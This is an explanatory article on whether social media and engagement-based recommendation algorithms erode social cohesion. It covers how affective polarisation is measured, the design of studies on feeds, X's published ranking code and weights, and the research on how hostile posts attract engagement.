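# Social media, social cohesion and AI recommendation: the evidence on polarisation, shared norms and unrest

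## Social cohesion, polarisation and how they are measured

Social cohesion is the trust, ties, shared norms and willingness to cooperate that let the members of a society live together. People have disputed for more than a decade whether social media weakens it. Social media platforms are services such as Facebook, X and Reddit, where people both publish and read material. Nearly five billion people use them (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*). On most platforms, a recommendation algorithm, a program that selects and orders posts for each user, determines much of what people see. The dispute therefore involves two easily confused questions: whether the platforms harm cohesion at all, and how much of any harm comes from the algorithm rather than from users themselves or from politics outside the platforms.

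### The parts of social cohesion

Definitions of social cohesion vary. Chan, To and Chan (2006), whose definition is repeated in a Taylor & Francis book on ageing in Asia, define it by people's attitudes: trust, a sense of belonging, and a willingness to participate and help. Sandra González-Bailón and Yphtach Lelkes start from what a platform could change. Their research review, summarised in *Reviewing the Evidence on Social Media and Social Cohesion* (Hendrix, 2023), traces the effects of social media through networks, information, norms and opportunities to cooperate.

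Networks are the ties between people. Ties between people from different social groups, which sociologists call bridging ties, carry unfamiliar information and can raise trust and economic opportunity. A platform can create more of these ties, or it can make it easier for people to associate only with people like themselves. Trust is the expectation that others, including strangers, will deal fairly. Norms are the shared rules about what one may say or do. Networks, trust and norms make cooperation possible, from neighbours organising in an emergency to parties accepting a compromise.

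A society losing cohesion would show it in several ways, though not necessarily all at once. Fewer friendships would cross party, ethnic or religious lines. More people would tell interviewers that strangers cannot be trusted. Threats that once would have ruined a speaker's reputation would pass without comment, and the losers of an election would find it harder to accept the result. In the extreme case, there would be violence. Disagreement alone is not a sign of lost cohesion. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) treat conflict as a basic feature of democracy and see the problem as loyalty to one's own group combined with hostility to the other. In this literature, out-group hostility means contempt or anger aimed at people because they belong to another political, ethnic or religious group.

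González-Bailón and Lelkes, who found mixed evidence, compare damage to social cohesion with pollution from cars. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the transaction. A user may enjoy a feed and the company may profit from it while someone who has never opened the app is harmed. User satisfaction and time spent on a platform therefore cannot settle whether social media damages cohesion.

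A perceived norm is what a person believes most others think, do or approve of, and that belief can be badly wrong. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, surveyed 1,090 Americans across three studies. According to ScienceBlog's *A Handful of Toxic Accounts Are Warping How Americans See Each Other*, respondents estimated that about 43 per cent of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, compared with 3 per cent in platform data. They estimated that 47 per cent of Facebook users had shared false news, compared with a measured figure of about 8.5 per cent. In Annenberg School for Communication's *Is Social Media Good or Bad for Social Unity?*, an interview with both reviewers, González-Bailón suggests that conflict looks more general than it is because a vocal minority with unusually extreme views produces much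 of the political talk. The mistaken belief can still change behaviour, since people judge what is acceptable by what they think others do.

### Ideological and affective polarisation

Ideological polarisation is the distance between people's positions on policy. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The University of Arizona points out that two people can hold nearly the same views on taxes and immigration and still each think the other is selfish or a threat.

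Affective and ideological polarisation do not always move together. Research that *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) cites finds more affective polarisation in countries where one party usually holds power, such as France and Britain, than in countries that govern by broad agreement, such as Switzerland and the Netherlands. Ideological polarisation shows the opposite pattern. But in *Beyond Observational Relationships*, a ten-country experiment by Gidron, Adams and colleagues found that disputes over policy cause affective polarisation. Some of the dislike between political camps is therefore a response to real differences over what government should do.

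Most of the research on social media and polarisation concerns the affective kind, and most of that relies on one survey question.

### The feeling thermometer

The feeling thermometer is a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Interviewers for the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, tell respondents that ratings above 50 mean warm and favourable feelings towards a group, ratings below 50 mean unfavourable ones, and 50 itself means neither. The measure of affective polarisation is a subtraction:

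gap = rating of own side − rating of other side

Someone who rates their own side 75 and the other side 25 has a gap of 50. The gap falls to 48 if they warm by 2 degrees to the other side, but also if they cool by 2 degrees towards their own. A study that reports only the gap therefore doesn't show which rating changed. The *Election 2024 Report* found that after the 2024 American election, Democrats felt about 5 per cent colder towards fellow Democrats, while their feelings about Republicans stayed the same.

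In a system with more than two parties, each respondent has several rival parties to rate. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, take the gap between a respondent's rating of her own party and her rating of each rival, then average the gaps, weighting each rival by its number of supporters. Suppose a voter rates her own party at 80. She rates one rival, which has 30 per cent of all party supporters, at 40, and another, which has 10 per cent, at 20. The gaps are 40 and 60, the weights are three quarters and one quarter, and her score is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 45.

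Boxell and colleagues report that the average American partisan had a gap of 27.4 degrees in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020, a rise of roughly 0.7 degrees a year. A straight line through all seventeen surveys has a slope of 0.56, close to the 0.6 degrees a year that Stray and colleagues use as their benchmark. By that benchmark, the 2-degree change in the example undoes a little over three years of the national rise. Boxell and colleagues warn that the line is only a convenient summary, because the series does not climb evenly. The benchmark is also specific to the United States. Polarisation fell in six of the twelve wealthy democracies that Boxell and colleagues studied, and many countries in Africa and Asia have no estimate at all.

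Nearly all of the American change comes from colder ratings of the other party. In interviews, the average rating of the opposing party fell from 48 degrees in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), while people's ratings of their own party have been fairly stable since the mid-1970s. Respondents who complete the survey on their own rate the other party 6 to 8 degrees lower than those who are interviewed, so part of a trend can come from a change in survey method. The question wording also changed after 1982, from "Democrats" and "Republicans" to the names of the parties.

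When asked about a party, many people seem to think of its leaders and activists rather than the neighbours who vote for it, which matters for cohesion. A low rating indicates an unfavourable view, which is milder than hatred.

### Does dislike lead to violence or undemocratic acts?

A wide gap in survey responses is little reason to worry about cohesion if it has no consequences outside the survey. Kokkonen and Harteveld (2025), in *Affective polarization, democratic norms, and support for elite transgression*, describe two ways in which dislike could damage democracy. People who detest the other camp see it as more threatening, which makes its rights and victories harder to accept. They may also come to hold opponents to democratic rules while treating those rules as optional for their own side. But dislike of fellow citizens may have little effect on how people judge politicians or abstract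 principles. Strong party loyalty could produce both the dislike and the disregard for rules, and a weak commitment to democracy could itself make people quicker to hate. A correlation between dislike and disregard for rules cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

Experiments can test, at least in part, whether making people feel warmer towards political opponents changes anything else. In American experiments, it mostly has not. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that neither disagreement within people's own party nor agreement from the other party meaningfully changed their willingness to justify political violence or undemocratic acts. Most participants already rejected such acts, so their willingness to justify them had little room to fall.

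Results from other countries differ. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment that Harteveld, Berntzen and colleagues ran in nine democracies. They told a third of the participants that people across political divides have a lot in common, and asked them to name at least three similarities. Where the exercise worked, feelings shifted by 3 to 10 degrees, equivalent to about five to eighteen years of the American rise in polarisation. Participants became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles, though not in the United States. Support for aggression did not change.

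Whether studies find that dislike between parties weakens democratic norms may depend partly on how they measure that dislike. *Partisan Antipathy and the Erosion of Democratic Norms* tests a different definition and measure of it, and reports that dislike measured this way does undermine support for democratic fair play. A wider review, *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, finds "scant evidence" of a direct link in the United States, though it concludes that polarisation has probably made democracy work less well. On balance, the evidence for an effect is stronger for intolerance than for violence, and stronger outside the United States than within it. A narrower thermometer gap does not by itself show that a feed has made violence less likely, so researchers have to measure that effect separately.

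### Two meanings of "network effect"

People who write about social media use "network effect" in two senses. In economics, it means that a platform's value to one person depends on how many others use it. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. This also makes a platform hard to leave. Someone who dislikes what it has become may stay because their friends, customers and news sources are all there, while a rival with a better feed starts with no users.

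In research on polarisation, a spillover occurs when a change in what one person sees also affects other people. Stray and colleagues expect users who become less polarised to share less polarising material, which would then improve their friends' feeds. Spillovers can also make an experiment's results less clear. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a user whom researchers switch to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. The user's friends still have the ordinary algorithm and pass on what it shows them, so it continues to affect what the user sees.

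### What the different kinds of study can show

An audit compares what an algorithm shows people with a baseline, such as the chronological feed. If angry posts about opponents make up a larger share of the algorithmic feed than of the baseline, the algorithm amplifies them. The result depends on the baseline, and it cannot show whether reading the posts changed anybody.

Researchers use field experiments to measure effects on people. They randomly assign real users to different conditions, such as an altered feed or the usual one, and compare the groups after weeks or months of ordinary use. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is due to the feed. The result holds for those users over that period. Changing the feed for everyone for ten years could have a different effect, partly because of spillovers.

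A natural experiment uses an event outside the researchers' control, such as an outage or the arrival of fast internet in some towns before others. It can cover whole communities and outcomes such as hate crimes, which are too rare for most field experiments. But researchers have to assume that nothing other than social media explains the differences they find, and they can't fully check this. If fast internet reached richer towns first, or changed local life in ways unconnected with social media, they can mistake the effects of wealth or of those other changes for effects of social media.

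Many of these studies report their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on an outcome, which gives questions with different scales a common unit. In 1978 the SD of the American thermometer gap was 26.7 degrees, so an effect of 0.1 SD is about 2.7 degrees, or nearly five years of the long-run rise. That is a small change for an individual. If scores follow a bell curve, it moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th or the 46th, depending on the direction. The same change matters more across a whole country, if it lasts. The conversion between degrees and SD also varies with the sample and the question. Stray and colleagues report a drop of about 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap, but only 0.027 SD in an index that also covers willingness to be friends with opponents.

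In *Social media and political dysfunction*, an ongoing review open to criticism from other researchers, Haidt and Bail judged the general question about social media and democracy too broad to answer and split it into seven narrower ones. Researchers still disagree about the general question and hold three views. The first is that algorithms drive people apart by ranking posts on the likes, replies and viewing time they are expected to attract, which rewards hostility. The second is that platforms and their algorithms have small effects, and that division comes mainly from party politics and social change. The third is that constant contact among very large numbers of people sets them against each other, whatever order their posts appear in.

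## How a feed decides which posts to show

Engagement means recorded user actions such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by the engagement a model predicts each will get from the user. Whether this favours hostile posts depends partly on which actions a company chooses to predict and how much it values each one, and companies seldom publish either. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has released parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Most of the public detail about how large feeds work therefore concerns X, and other platforms may weigh actions differently.

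### One post on its way to the screen

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, audited the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X published in September 2025. They began with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the component that makes it. To show how the components fit together, they followed one reply by a paying subscriber as the system considered it for a viewer who does not follow that subscriber.

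Before the reply can be scored, it has to be among the roughly 1,700 candidate posts that X's software gathers when the viewer opens the For You feed. According to X's documentation for the repository, about half of these come from a search index of posts by accounts the viewer follows. The reply has to come from one of about 35 other sources, which look for posts by strangers. Some of these sources use a grouping of about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities of interest to estimate how well a post matches the viewer's tastes. A post that no source retrieves cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have scored.

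The software then discards duplicates, candidates more than 48 hours old, and posts the viewer has already seen. It attaches information to the remaining posts. For the reply, this includes the author's subscription status, a score for how closely the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched the option on, a set of labels from Grok. Grok is X's large language model, a type of program that is trained on text and used to run chatbots.

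Next, a ranking model named Navi estimates 15 probabilities for this viewer and this post, including the chances that the viewer will like, reply to or repost it. The software combines these into a single score and then adjusts it. With the default settings, it multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 56.25% of the original score.

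After scoring, four more filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence, if X has switched these filters on. Finally, the software combines the ranked posts with advertisements, suggested accounts and other material from about twenty modules, and places this added material at fixed positions. The feed the viewer sees therefore differs slightly from the ranking.

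### How the score is calculated

Each action has a weight, a number that determines how much the action counts. The software multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of the action and adds up the results:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The model supplies the probabilities, which vary from one viewer to the next. People at the company set the weights.

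The weights reported for Twitter in 2023 are a useful example, though they are now out of date. According to Bekavac and Mayer, a widely read blog post by S. Messing that April reported that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and that a reply the tweet's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a reading of the same release, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply.

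Suppose the system has two posts about a flood to rank for one viewer. Post A is a photograph of a street under water. Post B blames the flood on a political party. The model expects the viewer to be more likely to like the photograph and more likely to reply to the accusation. Counting a like as 1 and leaving out all other actions, the scores are:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, in likes |
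|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.58 |

Post B ranks higher, with about two and a half times the score, despite having fewer than half the expected likes. Replies account for 0.54 of its score of 0.58. The formula counts a reply that insults the author the same as one that thanks him, so a post that starts an argument gains as much from replies as one that starts a friendly conversation, if both are equally likely to get a reply.

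Posts that provoke argument don't always rank highest. Twitter's 2023 formula also gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet". The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this because users can improve their own feeds by marking what they don't want. An inflammatory post may attract both replies and complaints, and its rank depends on how likely the model predicts each to be. The weights also change. Twitter had updated its published file once before the institute described it, and Facebook's 2018 ranking change was largely a change of weights.

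The weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, so a reply that somebody else has already posted does not add the equivalent of 27 likes to the score. Existing replies affect the score only as far as they change the model's predictions for that viewer.

### What the 2025 code left out

Bekavac and Mayer could describe X's ranking system in detail because X had published the code, but they could not say what the system favoured. The 2025 code contains 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default, and X sets the real values elsewhere while the system is running. The code shows that the system predicts replies, but not whether a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, twice as much or not at all.

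The weights are one of 13 missing components that Bekavac and Mayer call dead-ends, points where working code depends on something absent from the release. The release also lacks the ranking models, the whole product behind a video carousel in the feed, and the process that selects "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into the pool of candidates. Some of these omissions have ordinary reasons, since a company has trade secrets and spammers could use a full description of the filters to get around them. But outsiders cannot judge whether such reasons explain a particular omission.

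X's published code no longer shows how a paid subscription affects the ranking of an author's posts. In the first 2023 release, the system multiplied a paying subscriber's scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. The 2025 code does not include those multipliers, but the ranking model still receives the author's subscription status as an input. That input may raise or lower scores by an amount that nobody outside X can calculate.

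When X switches on Grok's labelling, each post gets 13 annotations, including whether it is spam, whether it is "low quality", how far it counts as "slop" and whether it leans left, right or neither. Filters or the ranking model use several of these labels. The release doesn't define the criteria for any of them, because Grok makes the judgement and the rest of the code receives only the result. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. For example, Bekavac and Mayer report that the "safety blocklist" of Muse, an AI agent made by Facebook's owner, Meta, included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

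The political label does not appear to affect ranking. A comment in the code describes it as a measurement that does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that used it. They also found that the system can record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it has shown each viewer. That function is off by default, and it is unclear from the code what other systems might do with the records.

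Unlike older filtering programs, a language model may label the same post differently if it processes it twice. X stores Grok's labels, so each post keeps its original one, but an auditor who ran the post through Grok again could get a different label. Publishing Grok's instructions would help outsiders understand a label but would not let them reproduce it reliably.

### The 2026 rewrite

In January 2026 X published a new version of the system in a separate repository. Its documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) by xAI, the company that develops Grok, describes a feed that still combines posts from followed accounts with posts by strangers but now "ranks everything using a Grok-based transformer model". A transformer is the type of neural network used in modern language models, and it learns which items in a sequence help to predict something else. The sequence is text in a chatbot,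 but X's ranking model works from the viewer's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions, according to the trade site PPC Land.

The term "Grok-based" can therefore mislead. xAI adapted the code for its transformer from Grok-1, a language model it had released earlier, but this shared design does not establish that a chatbot reads every post and decides who should see it. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, describes Grok's role in choosing posts as unclear from the published code. In the 2025 code, Grok labels posts and a separate model ranks them, while in the 2026 code a network with Grok's design does the ranking.

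X also announced that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a piece of information that engineers chose in advance for the system to calculate, such as how many of the people you follow have liked an author's posts. The new model instead learns useful patterns from the record of behaviour. This may improve its predictions, but outsiders can learn less from reading the code. If the model learns that a certain viewer replies to insults aimed at the other party, it will rank such insults highly for that viewer, even though no line of code mentions insults or parties. Older models could learn the same thing, but an outsider could start by examining their list of inputs.

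An update to X's published code on 15 May 2026 let outsiders run the retrieval and ranking steps together, and added components for advertising, finding candidate posts and analysing content. X released the working weights on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report, says the enlarged code is 10 to 15 times its previous size and includes filters and the values that weight different signals. The complaint that X keeps its weights secret is correct for the 2025 repository that Bekavac and Mayer examined, but X has now published a set for the newer one.

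The marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026) copied out the August values in *X published the real rules of reach*. The right-hand column below shows them converted into likes.

| Predicted action | Weight | In likes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | 20 | 40 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | 0.008 |
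| Block the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Report the post | −234 | −468 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned, AI-assisted reading of the same code, gives the same main figures. Neither source is a research paper, but the weights are plain numbers in a public file, so mistakes would be easy to catch.

According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect how often people take an action as well as how much X values it. Few people copy links, so the predicted probability is tiny and needs a large multiplier to have any effect. Reports are also rare. If the predicted probability of a report is one in 100,000, a weight of −468 likes lowers the post's score by less than 0.005 likes.

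Under the August weights, the accusation about the flood (post B) still outranks the flood photograph (post A), but more narrowly. Post A scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.15 likes, and post B scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.24. The two would tie if the model put the viewer's chance of marking B "not interested" about 0.1 percentage points higher than for A, or the chance of reporting B about 0.02 percentage points higher. The gap widens when two users follow each other, because X raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20, which is worth 40 likes. The photograph then scores 0.30 and the accusation 0.84. The published weights thus favour an argumentative post if people answer it without complaining about it, and favour it more among users who follow each other. Only data from real feeds can establish how often political posts meet that condition.

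Every action in the table is one the viewer might take. The score therefore leaves out harm to other people, the externality that González-Bailón and Lelkes describe, unless that harm leads viewers to complain.

The rest of the pipeline has kept the same general structure. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the new system gathers a few thousand candidates and makes about sixty predictions for each. It selects 50 posts, of which 35 reach the feed. The other 15 are a reserve, because filters can remove posts at the last moment.

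X still adjusts the weighted sum in several ways, despite its claim to have dropped most of its heuristics. If the predicted complaints outweigh everything else, the system compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, below all posts with a positive balance. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third keeps 43.75 per cent, and later ones keep less, down to a minimum of 25 per cent. Posts by strangers still lose a quarter of their score, and replies and reposts from followed accounts now do too, which favours original posts by accounts the viewer follows. In the flood example, the accusation, coming from a stranger, would fall from 0.24 to 0.18 but still rank above a photograph from an account the viewer follows.

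A post from an account the viewer does not follow must also pass 26 extra checks. Some are deliberately over-sensitive and catch harmless posts along with spam. X tolerates these mistakes in its recommendations because the viewer loses a post they never asked for. As a result, the author's followers may see a post that the system withholds from everyone else. At the end, the software can reorder posts again to keep advertisements away from material that might embarrass the advertiser.

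### Which code runs the live feed

The two repositories describe different systems, and either could be considered official. Bekavac and Mayer chose the older one because X's help pages and transparency materials refer to it, and because they had begun their analysis before the newer one appeared. They limit their findings to the published code and make no claim about what X actually runs. They also found that this code contains parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 feed no longer uses.

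The 2026 repository is probably the better guide to the present feed. xAI describes it as the core system behind For You. Social Media Today reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, has said AI alone has driven the feed since November 2025, which fits the new design much better than the old one. In the 2025 code, Phoenix, the new system's ranking model, was an alternative to Navi that X had left switched off by default. X has also kept adding to the new repository, whereas it made only two substantial updates to the old one between its release in March 2023 and the audit.

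None of this proves that the published code matches the code on X's servers. People can inspect the published code, but they can't see from outside which program produced their feed. X has partly addressed this problem. Its vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run parts of the system themselves, including the ranker. A new settings page lets regular posters download a record of any labels X has applied to their posts or account. In July 2026 Musk also promised to invite outside reviewers to check whether the running system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Until those reviewers report, outsiders have only X's word that the two match.

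The August weights may also be out of date already. On 20 October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two changes intended to make the feed rely less on signals such as likes, reposts and replies. The flood example therefore illustrates how the formula works, but it may not predict what X would show someone today.

### Meta's plan to use language models

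Like X, Meta is working to bring large language models (LLMs) into its feeds. On the company's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was working on "merging LLMs with the recommendation systems that power Facebook, Instagram, Threads" and its advertising, as quoted by Bekavac and Mayer. "Merging" could mean using a model to label posts, as Grok does in X's 2025 code, using a ranker with the design of a language model, as in X's 2026 code, or both.

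An auditor of a labelling model would want the definitions of the labels, the instructions given to the model and a sample of its decisions. These would be of little use for auditing a ranker that learns from behaviour. The auditor would instead need to know what the model predicts for different users and how the company weights those predictions. European Union law lets approved researchers request some non-public data from very large platforms. Without such access, researchers have to infer how Facebook and Instagram rank posts by comparing what different users see.

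## The case that engagement-based ranking rewards hostility and changes norms

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jay Van Bavel, William Brady and Steve Rathje have done much to develop the view that ranking by engagement makes public life more hostile. Their combined work forms a four-step argument. First, hostile posts attract more engagement than other posts, so a formula that adds up predicted engagement places them higher. Second, people who post notice what gets a response and write more of it. Third, the whole stock of posts becomes more hostile, even for users who never respond to hostile posts. Fourth, readers assume that the public behaves like a few very active accounts, and come to see hostility as normal. The evidence is strongest on what draws engagement and how readers misjudge the public, and weakest on whether the supply of posts has changed.

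In *Yes, Social Media Really is Undermining Democracy*, Haidt (2022) concedes that researchers have not agreed that social media is harmful, but he argues that this should not reassure anyone. He points out that researchers assume there is no effect until they have strong evidence of one. A study takes a couple of years and a review of many studies takes five or more, while a platform can change completely in that time. He compares Meta's appeals to unsettled science with those of the tobacco companies. His argument explains why proof might be slow to arrive if the harm were real, but it does not make the harm more likely. Haidt also allows that the alarm may turn out to be another moral panic, like the one over television.

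### Hostile posts and engagement

The most cited evidence on engagement is *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021), which analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. It counted the words in each post that referred to the other political side, either by naming its politicians or by using labels such as "left-wing" and "conservative". It then estimated how the number of shares varied with that count, controlling for the account's number of followers and whether the post had a link or a picture. Each additional word about the other side was associated with a 67 per cent increase in the odds of sharing. That increase was 4.8 times as large as the one for a negative word and 6.7 times as large as the one for a word with both moral and emotional content, a type of word that earlier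 research had linked to sharing.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that each extra word about the other side raised sharing of news outlets' posts by between 29 and 57 per cent, depending on the platform and the outlet's politics. For posts by members of Congress, the increase was between 58 and 180 per cent. The pattern held for both parties and did not depend on mentions of Donald Trump. On Facebook, each word about conservatives multiplied "angry" reactions to liberal outlets' posts by 3.3, and each word about liberals multiplied "angry" reactions to conservative outlets' posts by 1.8. Words about the author's own side were associated with "love" reactions.

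These figures measure mentions of opponents, which are not always hostile. One of the most shared posts by a liberal outlet simply announced that the House had impeached Trump, but it counts the same as one of the most shared by a conservative outlet, which read "Every American needs to see Joe Biden's latest brain freeze". PsyPost's *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* also notes that the algorithm decides how many people see a post, so the number of shares partly reflects earlier ranking. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, tried to get beyond correlation using 43,932 headlines and concluded that negative wording and group labels each add to a headline's readership. That makes it less likely that ranking alone produces the pattern, though choosing a headline is a simpler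 act than sharing a post where friends can see it.

An experiment can avoid the circularity by changing what people see. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 Americans, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts and comments from about half the participants, chosen at random. A program predicted the share of human raters who would find each text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, typically within half a second, and the material below moved up to fill the gap. It hid about 7 per cent of what the platforms tried to show, which cut the average toxicity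 of what people saw by 73 per cent.

People with the cleaner feeds spent 1.3 minutes a day (9.2 per cent) less on Facebook and 6.8 per cent less time on YouTube. The fall in time on Twitter was too small to distinguish from chance. Facebook had 27 per cent fewer chances to show them an advertisement. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly rival social media. If only one platform removed toxic posts, it would therefore lose some attention to competitors, while other sites and the public would share the benefit.

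The experiment gives less support to the idea that people reward toxic posts in public. Hiding them had no clear effect on how often participants liked, reposted or wrote posts on Twitter, and only a weak one on Facebook. It did reduce a private action, opening the comments under a post, by 24 per cent on Facebook and 13 per cent on Twitter. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Participants also rated a hateful post as less entertaining than a similar harmless one, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read other hateful posts.

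Toxicity thus seems to hold people's attention without winning their approval. Van Bavel compares it to a car crash, which drivers slow down to look at even though they do not want more wrecks on the road. A ranking formula that gives heavy weight to clicks and viewing time will therefore favour toxic posts more than one that relies on likes. Audits test whether hostile posts rise in real feeds. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reported a study which found that X's algorithm favours ragebait, or material meant to provoke anger.

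### Learning from likes

If hostile posts do get a better response, people may learn to write more of them. Psychologists call this reinforcement learning, in which rewarded actions become more frequent. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), tested for this effect in 12.7 million tweets, the complete histories of 7,331 Twitter users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court and half about a passenger whom officers dragged off a plane. The researchers trained a program on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

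When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on the next day of tweeting. The estimate controls for how much the user tweeted, their number of followers and the feedback on their other tweets. Brady and colleagues call the effect small but argue that it can add up over time and across a network. Feedback on negative tweets in general had a weaker effect among the politically engaged users and none among the others, so the learning seems to have been specific to outrage.

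Correlations like this have other possible explanations. A scandal that grows over two days could produce both more likes on the first day and more outrage on the second, although the result survived a check for events on particular days. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through twelve tweets from an invented network, then chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as they could. In the first experiment outrage earned more likes, and participants chose it more and more often. They also learned from the tweets they had scrolled through. If three quarters of those tweets were outraged, the odds were nearly five to one that participants would choose outrage first, before they had received any likes. These participants then changed less in response to likes, because they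 had less left to learn.

The experiments show that people who are trying to get likes can learn from them to express outrage. Outside the laboratory, people also post to inform friends, to sell things or because they are furious, so the 2 to 3 per cent figure is a better guide to the effect of likes there. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* adds evidence, from four large online datasets and an experiment, that rewards affect when people post. The paper supports the general mechanism but does not test whether people become more hostile.

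In the toxicity experiment, participants whose extension hid toxic posts wrote posts and comments that were 30 per cent less toxic on Facebook and 25 per cent less toxic on Twitter, relative to the average. The measure is toxicity per post, so it does not fall merely because people post less. Some of the drop may have occurred because people who didn't see insults had none to answer in kind. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), another large experiment, found that users whose exposure changed shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they viewed fewer posts altogether and partly because they became less likely to share the toxic ones they did see. Learned behaviour therefore explains at most the smaller part of that result.

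### Facebook's 2018 change

The learning argument applies more strongly to professionals, who watch their engagement numbers daily and can deliberately change what they post. Facebook gave them a reason to do so in 2018, when it changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", especially comments, reactions and reshares. The company said it wanted to bring people closer together. Rathje and his colleagues, quoted by PsyPost, concluded that the change may instead have favoured posts expressing animosity towards the other side.

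The weights explain how that could happen. Facebook once counted an angry reaction as five likes, as Van Bavel recalled in an interview with the Sustainable Media Center, in *The Funhouse Mirror*. If the system predicts 100 likes and 20 angry reactions for a liberal outlet's post, the post scores 100 + 5 × 20 = 200. Adding one word about conservatives would raise the score to about 430 if likes stayed the same and angry reactions rose by the factor of 3.3 that Rathje and colleagues measured. An editor could notice the difference in traffic without knowing the formula.

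In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which Facebook researchers described publishers and political parties turning to angrier and more sensational posts because those did better after the 2018 ranking change. This evidence is closer to how publishers and parties actually post than any laboratory study. But much of it is testimony from the parties and publishers themselves, who had an interest in blaming the algorithm for their tone. American politics was also growing more hostile before 2018, so a comparison of posts from before and after the change would have to separate its effect from that trend.

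According to a newspaper report that Rathje and colleagues cite, a research team told Facebook's managers in 2018 that the company's algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness, and executives declined to make the changes the team proposed. Van Bavel told the Sustainable Media Center that another team built a version of the ranking that reduced hostility, and that Mark Zuckerberg had it turned off after learning that it slightly lowered engagement. Van Bavel concludes that the distortion is a choice. His account is second-hand, but the preference for engagement it describes is consistent with the fall in advertising that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured.

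### The supply of posts

Most experiments on feeds test whether a ranked feed changes the person who reads it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this overlooks how ranking changes what people post. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the messages available to everyone gradually change. He calls ranking a selection environment, by analogy with natural selection, in which surroundings determine which variants spread without anyone designing the outcome. Clementson writes about misinformation, but the same reasoning applies to hostility.

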